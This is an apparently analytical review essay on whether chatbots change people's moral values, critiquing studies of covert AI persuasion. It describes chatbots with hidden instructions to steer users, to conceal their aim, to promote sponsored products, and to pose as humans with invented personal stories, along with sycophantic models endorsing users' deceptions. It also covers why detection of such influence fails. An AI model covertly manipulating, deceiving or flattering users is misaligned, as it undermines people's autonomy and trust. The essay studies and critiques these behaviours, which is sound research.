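In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) claim that much shorter conversations can have lasting effects. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep, and a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the rating, and for the other four it chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

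The persuasive chatbot had hidden instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below it. (At exactly 5, it chose a direction at random.) It mostly used questions and comparisons. It brought up motives, pressure and missing information with people who had judged an act harshly, and foreseeable harm and the duties of the role with people who had judged it leniently. The conversations were one-way in the third sense, since the direction was fixed before anyone spoke. Because the direction depended on the participant's own rating, the chatbot could try to convince one student that nepotism was worse than he thought and another that it wasn't so bad.

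Average ratings moved in the intended directions. High ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Among the 26 people in the analysis who also had low ratings, those ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the control acts stayed at about 5.4.

This pattern could partly be regression to the mean. Suppose a student would rate the ruler case anywhere from 6 to 8 depending on her mood. If she gives it an 8 today, her next rating will probably be lower whether or not anyone argues with her. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. A chatbot that tries to push high ratings down and low ratings up will therefore seem to succeed even if its arguments have no effect. The stable average for the control acts doesn't rule this out, because rises and falls would cancel each other.

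In their supplement, Teng and colleagues respond by splitting the control acts into those that people first rated above 5 and those they first rated below 5. Immediately after the conversations, neither set of control ratings had changed significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had tried to change had moved in both directions. This is good evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect.

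The evidence for a lasting effect is much weaker. Between the second rating and the follow-up, high ratings of control acts fell by themselves, as regression to the mean predicts. The high ratings that the chatbot had already lowered didn't change significantly. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that persuasion lasted, but the gap between persuaded and control ratings also narrowed. If the effect lasted, the total change from the first rating to the last should be larger for persuaded acts than for control acts that started equally high or low. The supplement tests the change in each interval separately, but not the total change.

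The claim that the effect grew stronger over two weeks seems to come from a mistake with the effect sizes. Teng and colleagues combined both directions into an index of how far each person moved in the direction the chatbot was pushing, as a proportion of their first rating. For the immediate effect, they report t(50) = 3.514 and a Cohen's d of 0.181. In a paired comparison, d is normally t divided by the square root of the number of people, which here gives 3.514 ÷ √51, or about 0.49. For the follow-up, they report t(44) = 2.081 and a d of 0.413, but the same calculation gives 0.31. The reported effect more than doubles over the two weeks, but the recalculated effect falls by over a third.

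The reported Cohen's d values for each direction, which run as high as 2.269, appear to be standard deviations of the changes. Dividing the average changes by them nearly reproduces the paper's p-values and gives smaller effects. For people pushed to be stricter, d is 0.79 immediately and 0.65 at the follow-up. For the same people pushed to be more lenient, it is 0.54 and then 0.51. In the larger group of 47 who were pushed towards leniency, it stays at about 0.6. These effects are still sizeable for a five-minute conversation, but they didn't grow by the follow-up, and regression to the mean may account for part of them.

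Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and these ratings hardly changed. They shifted slightly overall right after the conversations, but the shift was gone two weeks later. When Teng and colleagues analysed each direction separately, the only change they found was that people pushed to be stricter gave higher punishment ratings at the follow-up. They point out that punishment is a separate judgement and that the chatbot was not instructed to change it. Still, a student who really came to think it was less wrong for a teacher to hit a sleepy pupil would normally want the teacher punished less.

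### Is a changed verdict a changed value?

A verdict depends on what someone believes about the case as well as on what she values. Suppose the student lowers her rating of the ruler case after the chatbot asks what pressure the teacher was under. She may object to hitting children as much as before, but now imagine an exhausted teacher instead of a cruel one. The scenario is a single sentence, so it leaves plenty of room to imagine different teachers.

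The trolley experiments give even less reason to think that values changed. If one sentence without reasons could change what a person values, a second sentence could presumably change it back the next day. More plausibly, many participants had no firm view about the bridge and adopted the one they were given. Lyu and colleagues have the best evidence of a deeper change, because their participants' judgements shifted in a pattern across 20 cases and the shift partly persisted without the chatbot, although these were the same cases the chatbot had discussed with them.

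If a person's moral value has changed, the change should affect how she judges cases that nobody has discussed. It should also affect related judgements, such as how much punishment someone deserves, whether she would feel guilty for doing the same thing, and what she would teach her children. It should sometimes lead her to do things she would rather not do. Ratings of imaginary acts can't show this last effect, because they don't require her to act.

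Behaviour isn't conclusive evidence of a change in values either, particularly right after the advice. Wolff's literature review describes experiments by Margarita Leib and colleagues in which people cheated more after an AI recommended dishonesty, as they did after a person recommended it. That doesn't mean they had stopped valuing honesty. They may have already wanted the money and been glad of an excuse.

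A later choice that requires people to give something up would be better evidence. Researchers could ask people to promise part of their payment to a small local charity, and then have them talk to the rules chatbot, the consequences chatbot, or one that discusses something unrelated. A month later, in what looks like a separate study, the same people would learn that another charity could do far more good with the money, and would choose whether to keep their promise. If the rules chatbot had changed people's values, those who talked to it should keep the promise more often than the unrelated group, and if the consequences chatbot had, those who talked to it should keep it less often. Neither chatbot would have mentioned charities, so people couldn't decide by recalling a verdict from the conversation.

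The same test applies outside the laboratory. If a chatbot has convinced the daughter that results matter more than promises, the change should affect more than where her father lives. For example, if she had promised to lend her brother her car for a week and then found that somebody else needed it more, she would be more likely to break that promise. If she moves her father into a home but still keeps inconvenient promises to everyone else, the chatbot has probably changed her mind about his care and not about promises.

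## Can an AI guide influence people without their noticing?

The students in Hong Kong who discussed a teacher hitting a pupil with a ruler didn't know that the chatbot had instructions about which way to push their ratings. That is one form of covert influence, which is influence whose existence, aim, beneficiary or workings the hearer doesn't know. There are four things the daughter might not know about the AI that advises her on her father:

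- It is an AI. She reads advice on a carers' forum from "Carol", and Carol is a language model.
- It is trying to persuade her. The chatbot seems to be helping her think, but its system prompt tells it to steer her towards a nursing home.
- It serves somebody else's interest. She can see that it favours nursing homes, but not that a chain of them pays for it.
- It works on her in a way she can't see. It starts with her father's safety because of something she typed about a fall last spring.

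A user can know some things about an AI guide and not others. Nearly everyone who opens ChatGPT knows it is an AI, but hardly anyone has seen its system prompt. Users may also guess a hidden purpose at once, while everyone, including the developer, may miss an influence that no one tried to hide.

### Not knowing it is an AI

In the 2026 US midterm campaign, some candidates used AI agents to text voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, one Democratic firm had sent more than 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. Most states don't require campaigns to tell voters they are texting with an AI.

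In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether an AI label changes how much a chatbot persuades people. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Those who saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner during it moved 13.1 points. The researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

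The label made no difference, apparently mainly because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, 98% to 99% of every group, including the one without a label, said so. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when people are fooled. Studies in which people believed a false label are better evidence for that. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports one with 1,601 Americans, whose views shifted by nearly 10 percentage points after reading AI-written arguments, whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody. In Tomaino's experiments, people who thought they were talking to a person argued back more and were persuaded less, so an operator who hid the AI might even persuade people less.

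All these studies used arguments. An argument about drug imports is equally good whoever makes it, but the weight of a personal story depends on who tells it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments, describes how the accounts took on invented identities. The experiment was over by the time moderators and users objected. Reddit banned the accounts, and the original paper was withdrawn from circulation, so there is no sound estimate of how many minds the accounts changed.

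Suppose Carol tells the daughter that she nursed her own father for three years and has regretted it ever since. If Carol is a language model, this never happened, and the daughter has no reason left to believe what Carol told her. People can evidently fail to notice an AI where they expect humans. Hiding the AI seems to make a general argument only slightly more persuasive, but it could make personal testimony much more persuasive, and the label experiments didn't test testimony.

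### Not knowing it is trying to persuade

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also had a third group, which saw the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions on it, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot behaved identically for everyone. In this third group, the shift was 6.3 points, about half that in the other two. People who saw the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder. They also scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point measure of how much they realised someone had been trying to persuade them.

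The experiment doesn't quite show that a chatbot's influence doubles when people don't know its aim. All three groups knew that the chatbot came from "a campaign promoting this policy", so everyone must have had some idea of its purpose. The card also revealed that the chatbot had orders to hide its aim, which might have reduced trust even among people who had already guessed that it wanted to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested these disclosures together and can't separate their effects. A fourth group, whose card gave the chatbot's position but left out the order to conceal it, would have helped to do so.

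Some evidence suggests that a speaker can state a persuasive aim openly without losing much influence. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied AI conversations with people who believed in conspiracy theories and found that telling them about the AI's persuasive aim did not detectably weaken its effect. An AI that supplied facts with no aim to persuade worked as well as one that had that aim. Perhaps people who believe a conspiracy theory expect anyone discussing it to try to change their minds, so they learned nothing new from the announcement. Or facts that people can check may lose less of their persuasive force when the speaker's motive is known.

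The people who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved 6.3 points, so a chatbot can influence people even when they know what it is doing.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Researchers asked participants in these studies to discuss a particular issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) came much closer to ordinary use. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The second used the same kind of chatbot without the covert persuasion. The third used the same chatbot as the second, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

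Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an attempt to persuade them.

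This is the best evidence yet on covert political persuasion in everyday use, and it is reassuring about elections. It is less clear what it means for a person who does bring up the topic. The 0.034 is an average over everyone in the group, and anyone who never mentioned the policy never heard the chatbot argue about it. The average effect is the share of people who heard the arguments multiplied by the average effect on those people. The same result is therefore compatible with very different stories:

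| Share of users who raised the topic | Average effect on those users |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 SD |
| 25% | 0.136 SD |
| 50% | 0.068 SD |
| 100% | 0.034 SD |

If, hypothetically, only one user in ten raised the topic, covert argument could have been about as powerful as the open conversation, but if everyone raised it several times, covert argument was weak. Low exposure seems likely, since people mostly use chatbots for practical guidance, information and writing, and few have much reason to discuss a particular economic policy. But low exposure may not fully explain the small effect. An argument slipped into an answer about something else is probably shorter than a conversation devoted to the subject, and users may also have noticed the chatbot's slant and discounted it.

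A campaign manager doesn't need to know which explanation is true, because the manager can't make people raise the topic. It matters a lot for value guidance, where users raise the topic themselves. The daughter might bring up her father every night for a month, and a chatbot with hidden instructions could argue each time. To measure the effect, researchers could wait until a user raised an issue and then randomly assign the chatbot to argue covertly, argue openly or stay neutral. The comparison would then include only people who had raised the issue.

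For now, it seems that a hidden aim can make a conversation more persuasive, perhaps by half or more, but has little effect on people who rarely have the relevant conversation.

### Not knowing whose interest it serves

A shopper may know that a chatbot is recommending a book without knowing that the publisher has paid for the recommendation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which regular readers browsed a catalogue of real eBooks and chose one, which they could keep or swap for a dollar. When the chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored titles, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, well above the rate when sponsored books were placed among the options without a sales pitch.

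Only 17.9% of the people who got the pitch detected any bias. When the chatbot also had to conceal what it was doing, the figure fell to 9.5%. In another version, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and labeled them "Sponsored". As with political persuasion, knowing about the interest didn't make people immune to it, and the chatbot still sold many more of these products than placement alone did.

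*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied hidden interests in advice people seek about their own lives. Each of 1,035 people in the US and UK picked a question, such as whether to put more time into a career to earn money or into a better quality of life. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100, in this case that overworking can improve life outcomes, then talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the belief again.

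Some of the chatbots had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on the chatbot, getting her to give up private data or selling her something. Others had a prosocial hidden incentive, such as supporting her well-being, and others had none. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot knew the user's profile, which made six conditions.

People's ratings changed by nearly 16 points on average, but this figure doesn't show how much the chatbots influenced them, because it ignores direction. A 16-point move away from what the hidden incentive favours counts the same as a 16-point move towards it. The changes had a standard deviation of about 22 and a median near zero. If they had followed a bell curve centred on zero, with no overall effect from the chatbots, the average size of a change would still have been about 0.8 × 22, or 17.6 points. The influence of a hidden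 incentive is the difference between people who were exposed to it and people who weren't, measured in the direction the incentive favours.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* is more informative about whether software could detect influence that the user doesn't notice. Shen and colleagues ran the conversations through several existing methods for spotting manipulation, deception or persuasion in text. Almost none of the scores was related to how far people's beliefs had moved. The best, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137 with the size of the change. When the researchers gave language models the transcript and the person's first belief rating and asked them to predict the second, the correlations between predicted and actual changes were 0.38 to 0.46. So a transcript does contain clues to how much a person's beliefs will move, but manipulative-looking sentences don't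 seem to be the main ones.

A clumsy appeal to guilt is easy to notice and resist. A chatbot working for a nursing-home chain could influence a daughter choosing care for her parent more effectively by giving her accurate information about falls and never mentioning home carers. *The Hidden Puppet Master* cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) in which chatbots with hidden manipulative objectives moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. A covert objective alone was nearly as effective as one combined with explicit psychological tactics.

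People discount what a speaker says when someone tells them the speaker is biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The strongest message about bias shown beforehand reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. Because ChatGPT was correcting mistakes, the people who became more suspicious learned less. Such suspicion makes people resist honest advisers as well as dishonest ones, and it depends on what they have heard about the adviser rather than what they notice in the conversation.

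The evidence that people miss the interest behind the advice is more direct than it is for the other three things that may be hidden. More than four in five of the book buyers failed to notice that interest.

### Not knowing how it works

Even a user who knows that she is talking to an AI, and knows its goals and who pays for it, may not know how it chooses what to write. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) tested an extreme case, a chatbot that adapted its arguments to people's heart rate and pupil size. Only some of them knew it was doing this. The study reports that the hidden adaptation affected persuasion, but it had only 24 participants, and its measurements aren't enough to explain how the sensing had this effect.

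Stored memories are a more ordinary example. In November 2026, after the midterm elections, researchers at Princeton repeated their audit of ChatGPT with 167 users. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that the slant of the answers again changed by more than their normal variation when memory was turned on, this time by 0.16 SD. The answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.08 SD, which could be chance. The share of answers to requests for voting advice that cited an official source of voting information fell from 78% before the election to zero afterwards.

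Any influence from such changes would be hard to notice. The researchers could compare answers with and without memory, but a user sees only one answer, and nothing in it shows which sentences would have been different for someone else.

Influence can be even harder to notice when it comes through a person's own writing. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested sentence completions favouring one side. These participants' posts and later survey answers leaned towards that side. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on other public issues in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). Most people didn't realise that the suggestions were biased, and warning them before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift.

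A warning may fail here because people can't act on it. Suppose the daughter is writing to her brother and the assistant completes "I can't" with "keep putting my own life on hold". The sentence is good and roughly what she feels, so she accepts it. Even if someone has warned her that the assistant leans towards nursing homes, she can't correct for the lean because she doesn't know what she would have written without it. She may also come to believe what the letter says, because people tend to believe what they have said.

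### Influence that nobody intended

A chatbot can also shift people's opinions when no one has chosen a bias for it, as the researchers did in the writing experiments. In a *PNAS Nexus* experiment with 1,912 people, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) compared AI summaries of historical events with Wikipedia's accounts of them. Even the default summaries, which the AI wrote without being told to favour a side, led readers to different opinions than Wikipedia's accounts did.

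The experiment shows that two ordinary-looking summaries can leave people with different views. It doesn't show that the AI summaries were the biased ones, since any account of a strike or a war has to leave most of it out, and Wikipedia's editors also choose what to include. The experiment also used one-way texts, so it isn't evidence about conversation.

Still, this kind of influence is harder to disclose than a hidden sponsor. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the card halved the chatbot's effect by revealing its instructions, but here there are no such instructions to reveal. If the daughter asks for a summary of what different traditions have taught about duties to parents, and the model gives three paragraphs to obligation and one to its limits, the developer may be as unaware of the imbalance as she is. She could find out only by reading another account. An AI guide can plainly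 influence people in this way without their noticing, and they will usually miss it. How much it changes their values is much less certain, since the experiments measured opinions about history and public issues.

### How to tell whether people noticed

It is harder to measure whether people noticed an attempt to persuade them than how far their views moved. In the study with 53 students, Teng and colleagues compared how much participants liked the persuasive and neutral chatbots and how convincing they found each, and the ratings were about equal. That is poor evidence that people missed the attempt, because they can like a chatbot and find it convincing while knowing that it is trying to persuade them.

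Asking people whether the chatbot was biased is better, but some will say yes even if it wasn't. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5% of the people who saw no AI label later remembered seeing one. Studies therefore need to compare the share of people who say yes with the share among people whom nobody tried to steer.

Suppose 18% of steered shoppers report bias, compared with 10% of shoppers who used an honest chatbot. If a fraction *p* of the steered shoppers noticed the bias and the rest reported it at the same 10% rate, then 0.18 = *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.10. This makes *p* about 0.09, so only about half of the steered shoppers who reported bias had noticed it.

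Asking people whether a chatbot was trying to influence them may also make them suspicious when they weren't before. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. Participants talk to a chatbot with a hidden incentive, then say in their own words what they think it was trying to achieve. The researchers reveal the incentive only afterward. Participants have noticed the influence if they write something like "it kept pushing the paid version", but probably not if they write "it was helping me plan".

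The participants then judge the advice again and report whether their opinion has changed. This second judgement tests whether the influence depended on their ignorance. If the daughter learns that a nursing-home chain paid for the advice and returns to her earlier view, she was relying on the chatbot's honesty. If she keeps the new view, she may have found the reasons good, or she may have grown used to the idea.

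Neither question shows whether people know how much their views have changed. Someone can recognize a sales pitch and still buy the product. Researchers could test this by asking people, after the conversation, to recall the rating they gave before it. If the daughter's rating for caring for her father at home fell from 70 to 55, but she sincerely remembers starting at 55, then she has missed the change even if she noticed the attempt to influence her.

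## Do the effects last and add up?

Nearly all the experiments on AI persuasion measured people's views within minutes of the conversation, but the daughter will take longer than that to decide about her father. If a chatbot's influence on her has gone by the time she signs anything, a shift of 13 percentage points tonight may not matter much. If every conversation has some lasting effect, however, even a shift of 2 points could matter to someone who asks a chatbot about her father every week.

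### What remains after months

In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. 36% of the original effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with expert persuaders, waited much longer. In September 2026 they invited everyone back, and 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 people who had discussed British policy rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. No earlier follow-up of AI persuasion by conversation had waited that long. Among the people who returned, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily be zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the human persuaders'.

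The effect on donations didn't last. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received a new £1 and again chose how much of it to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these later donations.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't preregister the follow-up, and almost a third of the policy participants didn't return. But people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers adjusted for the missing participants.

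They also argue that politeness can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months, since a person who once chose the answer she thought the researchers wanted has little reason to choose it again ten months later. That seems right about the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't show how much of the 11 points that disappeared was politeness.

The AI's effect doesn't seem to fade faster than a human's, though there was some reason to expect that it would. The AI's long, instant replies may leave people little time to think of objections, and views that people adopt without much thought tend not to last. But about 14% of the AI's effect remained at the follow-up, compared with about 5% of the humans' effect. The human figure is very uncertain, because the confidence interval runs up to 1.9 points, or about a quarter of the original effect, so we can't conclude from the follow-up that the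 AI's effect lasts longer.

The fading is mildly reassuring on the outcome account of indoctrination, because people whose minds a chatbot had closed should have kept their new views. But people can also lose a view by forgetting why they held it, which doesn't show that they were open to argument.

A temporary change of view can also have permanent results. Suppose the chatbot convinces the daughter in March that her father belongs in a home, and she sells his house in April. By December she has drifted back to thinking that he should live with her, but the chatbot's influence wore off too late to prevent the sale. An effect can change a one-time decision if it lasts until the person decides.

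### A conversation every month

Since part of the effect survives, repeated conversations might add up. To estimate how much, suppose the AI's 12.9-point effect shrank by the same proportion every month and reached 1.9 points after ten months. The proportion *s* that survives each month then satisfies 12.9 × *s*¹⁰ = 1.9, so *s* is about 0.826, or 83%.

If a person has one conversation a month about the same issue, and each adds 12.9 points, her total shift just after the second is 12.9 + 12.9 × 0.826, or about 23.6 points. If she continues indefinitely, the total approaches 12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.826), or about 74 points.

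A constant gain of 9.4 points per conversation isn't credible. Someone who started at 50 on a 0–100 scale would reach the top in her sixth conversation. The gains would probably shrink well before then, because people who already agree have less room to move. In the Levers study, the average shift was 9.4 points across all participants but 15.2 points among those who disagreed with the position at the start.

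The effect probably doesn't fade steadily either. If 83% survived each month, the Levers follow-up should have found about 83% of the effect after one month, and it found around 40%. The two studies used different models, so combining them gives only a rough picture, but it suggests that much of the effect disappears early and the rest fades slowly. Suppose 39% survives the first month and about 90% of what is left survives each month after that, which again leaves 1.9 points after ten months. The totals then look like this:

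| Monthly conversations so far | Total shift with steady fading (points) | Total shift with early fading (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 23.6 | 17.9 |
| 6 | 50.6 | 33.4 |
| 10 | 63.1 | 43.4 |
| No limit | 74 | 62 |

Early fading cuts the total after ten conversations by about a third, but 43 points would still be an enormous change. The total is implausibly large mainly because it assumes that every conversation is as effective as the first. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation about policy, and it would have to repeat many of them in a second conversation on the same policy. Someone who wasn't convinced by a claim the first time has little reason to be convinced when they hear it again.

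Repetition might still help a view last. A person who has half forgotten the arguments may need only a reminder, and a chatbot that reminded her every month could keep her near 13 points without ever moving her to 40. That influence would be very different from the kind in the table, and less dramatic, but it would mean that the September follow-up underestimates how long the effect lasts in people who keep talking to the chatbot.

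Nobody has properly tested whether the effects add up. In the policy experiments, participants could take part in several sessions, but each session within an experiment covered a different issue. Kalla's eight-week field experiment involved repeated contact, but some users may have heard the case many times and others never.

Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. Such a study would need to randomly assign people to one, three or ten conversations on one issue. It would also need to ask every group for ratings equally often, so that practice with the questions couldn't explain a difference. Later conversations should only repeat the first one's arguments for some people and add new arguments for others, to separate the effect of reminders from the effect of further persuasion. The last rating should come months after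 the last conversation.

Such a study would be hard to run because people who dislike hearing the same case every month will stop talking to the chatbot, and those who stay will be the easiest to persuade. The researchers would have to keep asking the dropouts for their views.

### Reach and skill

Even a very persuasive chatbot has no influence on people who don't use it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

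Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. Saving a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign, but it is small given that chatbots can generate arguments almost for free. Presumably most of the money is spent on finding people willing to listen.

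Total influence is roughly the number of people reached times the average effect on each. An advertisement that moves a million people by a tenth of a point has ten times the effect of a conversation that moves a thousand people by 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is, so exposure can matter more than persuasiveness. They add that websites and messaging services may tighten their checks that users are real people, which would make it harder for a persuasive AI to reach its targets.

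This argument is strong for election campaigns, where a candidate has to interrupt people who are thinking about something else. It is much weaker for value guidance, because users seek it out. A nursing-home chain would have to pay to reach the daughter, but the company that makes her usual chatbot wouldn't, because she opens the conversation herself and says what is worrying her.

So the argument from reach applies to outsiders who want to use AI to reach the public, but barely at all to the developers of the chatbots the public already consults. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a related way that power can become concentrated. Even if every side in a dispute can use the same highly persuasive models, the companies that supply them can still tilt the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

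How much influence the chatbot adds also depends on what it replaces. If the daughter would otherwise have asked nobody, all of its influence is additional. If she would have asked a cousin who believes that only a bad daughter puts her father in a home, asking the chatbot instead may expose her to less one-sided influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that researchers don't yet know how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion rather than adding to it.

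### The guide that agrees

A chatbot can also do harm by leaving a person's view unchanged. Suppose the daughter writes that her brother has done nothing for their father and that she wants to stop speaking to him. A sycophantic chatbot tells her that her anger is justified and she is right to protect herself. It hasn't persuaded her of anything new, so an experiment that measured only which side she was on would find no effect.

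Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared this kind of advice from 11 language models with advice from people. They found that the models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did, even when the user had mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

That comparison doesn't prove that the models were wrong, since human advisers can be too harsh. The experiments are better evidence of harm. In two of them, with 1,604 participants in total, people who received sycophantic advice about a conflict became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In one of the two experiments, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives.

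Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, and someone who says she won't apologise may still apologise the next day. People can also become surer that they are right without becoming closed-minded. The daughter might still change her mind about her brother if she learned that he had been paying their father's bills, but she is less likely to learn this if she has decided not to speak to him.

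The arguments against accumulation are weaker when a chatbot confirms what a person already believes. People persuaded of a new view tend to drift back towards their old one, but that drift doesn't undo the effect of having the old view confirmed. The chatbot also doesn't have to find new arguments each time, because the user will probably bring a new grievance. People prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, so they are likely to come back to it, and developers who train models on users' ratings have an incentive to make the problem worse.

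Anthropic researchers have looked for signs of harm in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had AI classifiers examine 1.5 million Claude conversations for what they call disempowerment potential. They looked for three kinds of risk: that the conversation would distort the user's picture of reality, that it would lead her to value judgements that weren't really her own, and that it would lead her to act against her values. Severe cases were rare:

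- about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs about reality
- about 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements
- about 1 in 6,000 for actions out of line with the user's values

The rate of 1 in 2,100 is an average over all conversations, including practical ones such as spreadsheet help. In Anthropic's other study, about 6% of users' conversations asked for personal guidance. If all the severe value distortions occurred in a similar 6% of conversations, the rate among those would be about 1 in 126. That assumption is extreme, and the two samples differ, but Sharma and colleagues found much higher rates in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than elsewhere.

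Their examples are close to the daughter's case. Claude sometimes gave definite moral verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account, and sometimes wrote whole personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found. The rate of such conversations also rose over time, although one can't tell from a transcript whether the models changed or people began bringing them more personal problems.

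The figures measure potential distortion, meaning they count conversations that look risky. A classifier can detect that Claude called a user's brother selfish and that she agreed, but not whether she already thought so. The number of people whose values a chatbot has actually distorted could therefore be lower. It could also be higher, because influence through what an answer leaves out would be hard for a classifier to detect.

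### Many people and few advisers

An influence that is too small to matter to one person may matter when it affects millions of people in the same direction. Suppose a million people each ask a different human adviser about care for their parents, and each adviser randomly leans 20 points towards either home care or nursing homes. The leans nearly cancel, so the average lean is about 0.02 points. If they all ask one chatbot that leans 2 points towards nursing homes, each person gets more balanced advice, but the average lean rises to 2 points.

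Human advisers aren't really independent of one another, since many go to the same churches and read the same newspapers. But there are far more of them than there are widely used chatbots, and the few chatbots learned from much the same text.

This advice may then influence later models through what people write. The daughter uses a chatbot's arguments when she writes to her brother, and she posts about her decision on a carers' forum. Some people post a chatbot's answer directly, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. If developers train later models on this text, those models will learn partly from the advice of earlier ones.

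*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines how such a loop could lead to lock-in, which it defines as a state in which feedback between people and AI has made a whole population confident of false beliefs. In its mathematical model, lock-in has two causes, the feedback loop itself and people's excessive trust in the AI.

An example much simpler than the paper's model shows why the two together are dangerous. Suppose everyone has weak evidence for some claim and thinks it 60% likely, which is odds of 3 to 2. A language model trained on what they write also puts it at 3 to 2. If people treat the model's answer as independent evidence, they multiply the two odds, get 9 to 4, and now think the claim about 69% likely. Developers train the next model on this more confident writing, and people again treat its answer as independent evidence. Their confidence rises to about 84%, and after one more round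 to about 96%.

People have only heard their own opinion repeated and counted it again, without learning anything new. Someone who realised that the model was repeating the public's view would stay at 60%, so the loop requires excessive trust as well as feedback.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* also reports simulations in which the loop made people's knowledge and values less diverse. Diversity fell before the population reached lock-in, so a drop could serve as an early warning. The researchers looked for such a drop in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They found that the concepts in the conversations became less diverse around the release of new versions of the model, which they conclude "partially" supports the hypothesis.

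This evidence is fairly weak. A new version may attract different users or encourage people to use it for different tasks, and either could reduce the range of concepts without changing anyone's beliefs. Conversations also aren't a sample of people's opinions. A user who only asks ChatGPT for help with code will add little conceptual variety to the collection, however unusual her moral views are.

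The definition also fits values less well than facts. Researchers can sometimes establish that a confident belief is false, but people disagree about whether a value can be false and how anyone would tell. Diversity of values is easier to measure, but it isn't always worth keeping. Hardly anyone regrets that fewer people now defend slavery. A loss of diversity would be worrying if it happened because people kept hearing the same advice, regardless of the reasons for that advice.

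Sycophancy should push in the opposite direction. A chatbot that agrees with everyone would reinforce both the daughter's view and her brother's, leaving them as far apart as before or further. A shared lean and sycophancy could also act together, with chatbots gradually giving people the same ideas about which considerations matter while making each person more certain of her own conclusion. A study that measured only the diversity of people's conclusions would miss both changes.

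### Persuasion and moral progress

Societies have sometimes discovered that their values were wrong, partly because nobody passes values on perfectly. Children ignore much of what their parents tell them, teachers depart from the curriculum, and members of strict movements meet people who have left, so old values can lose support.

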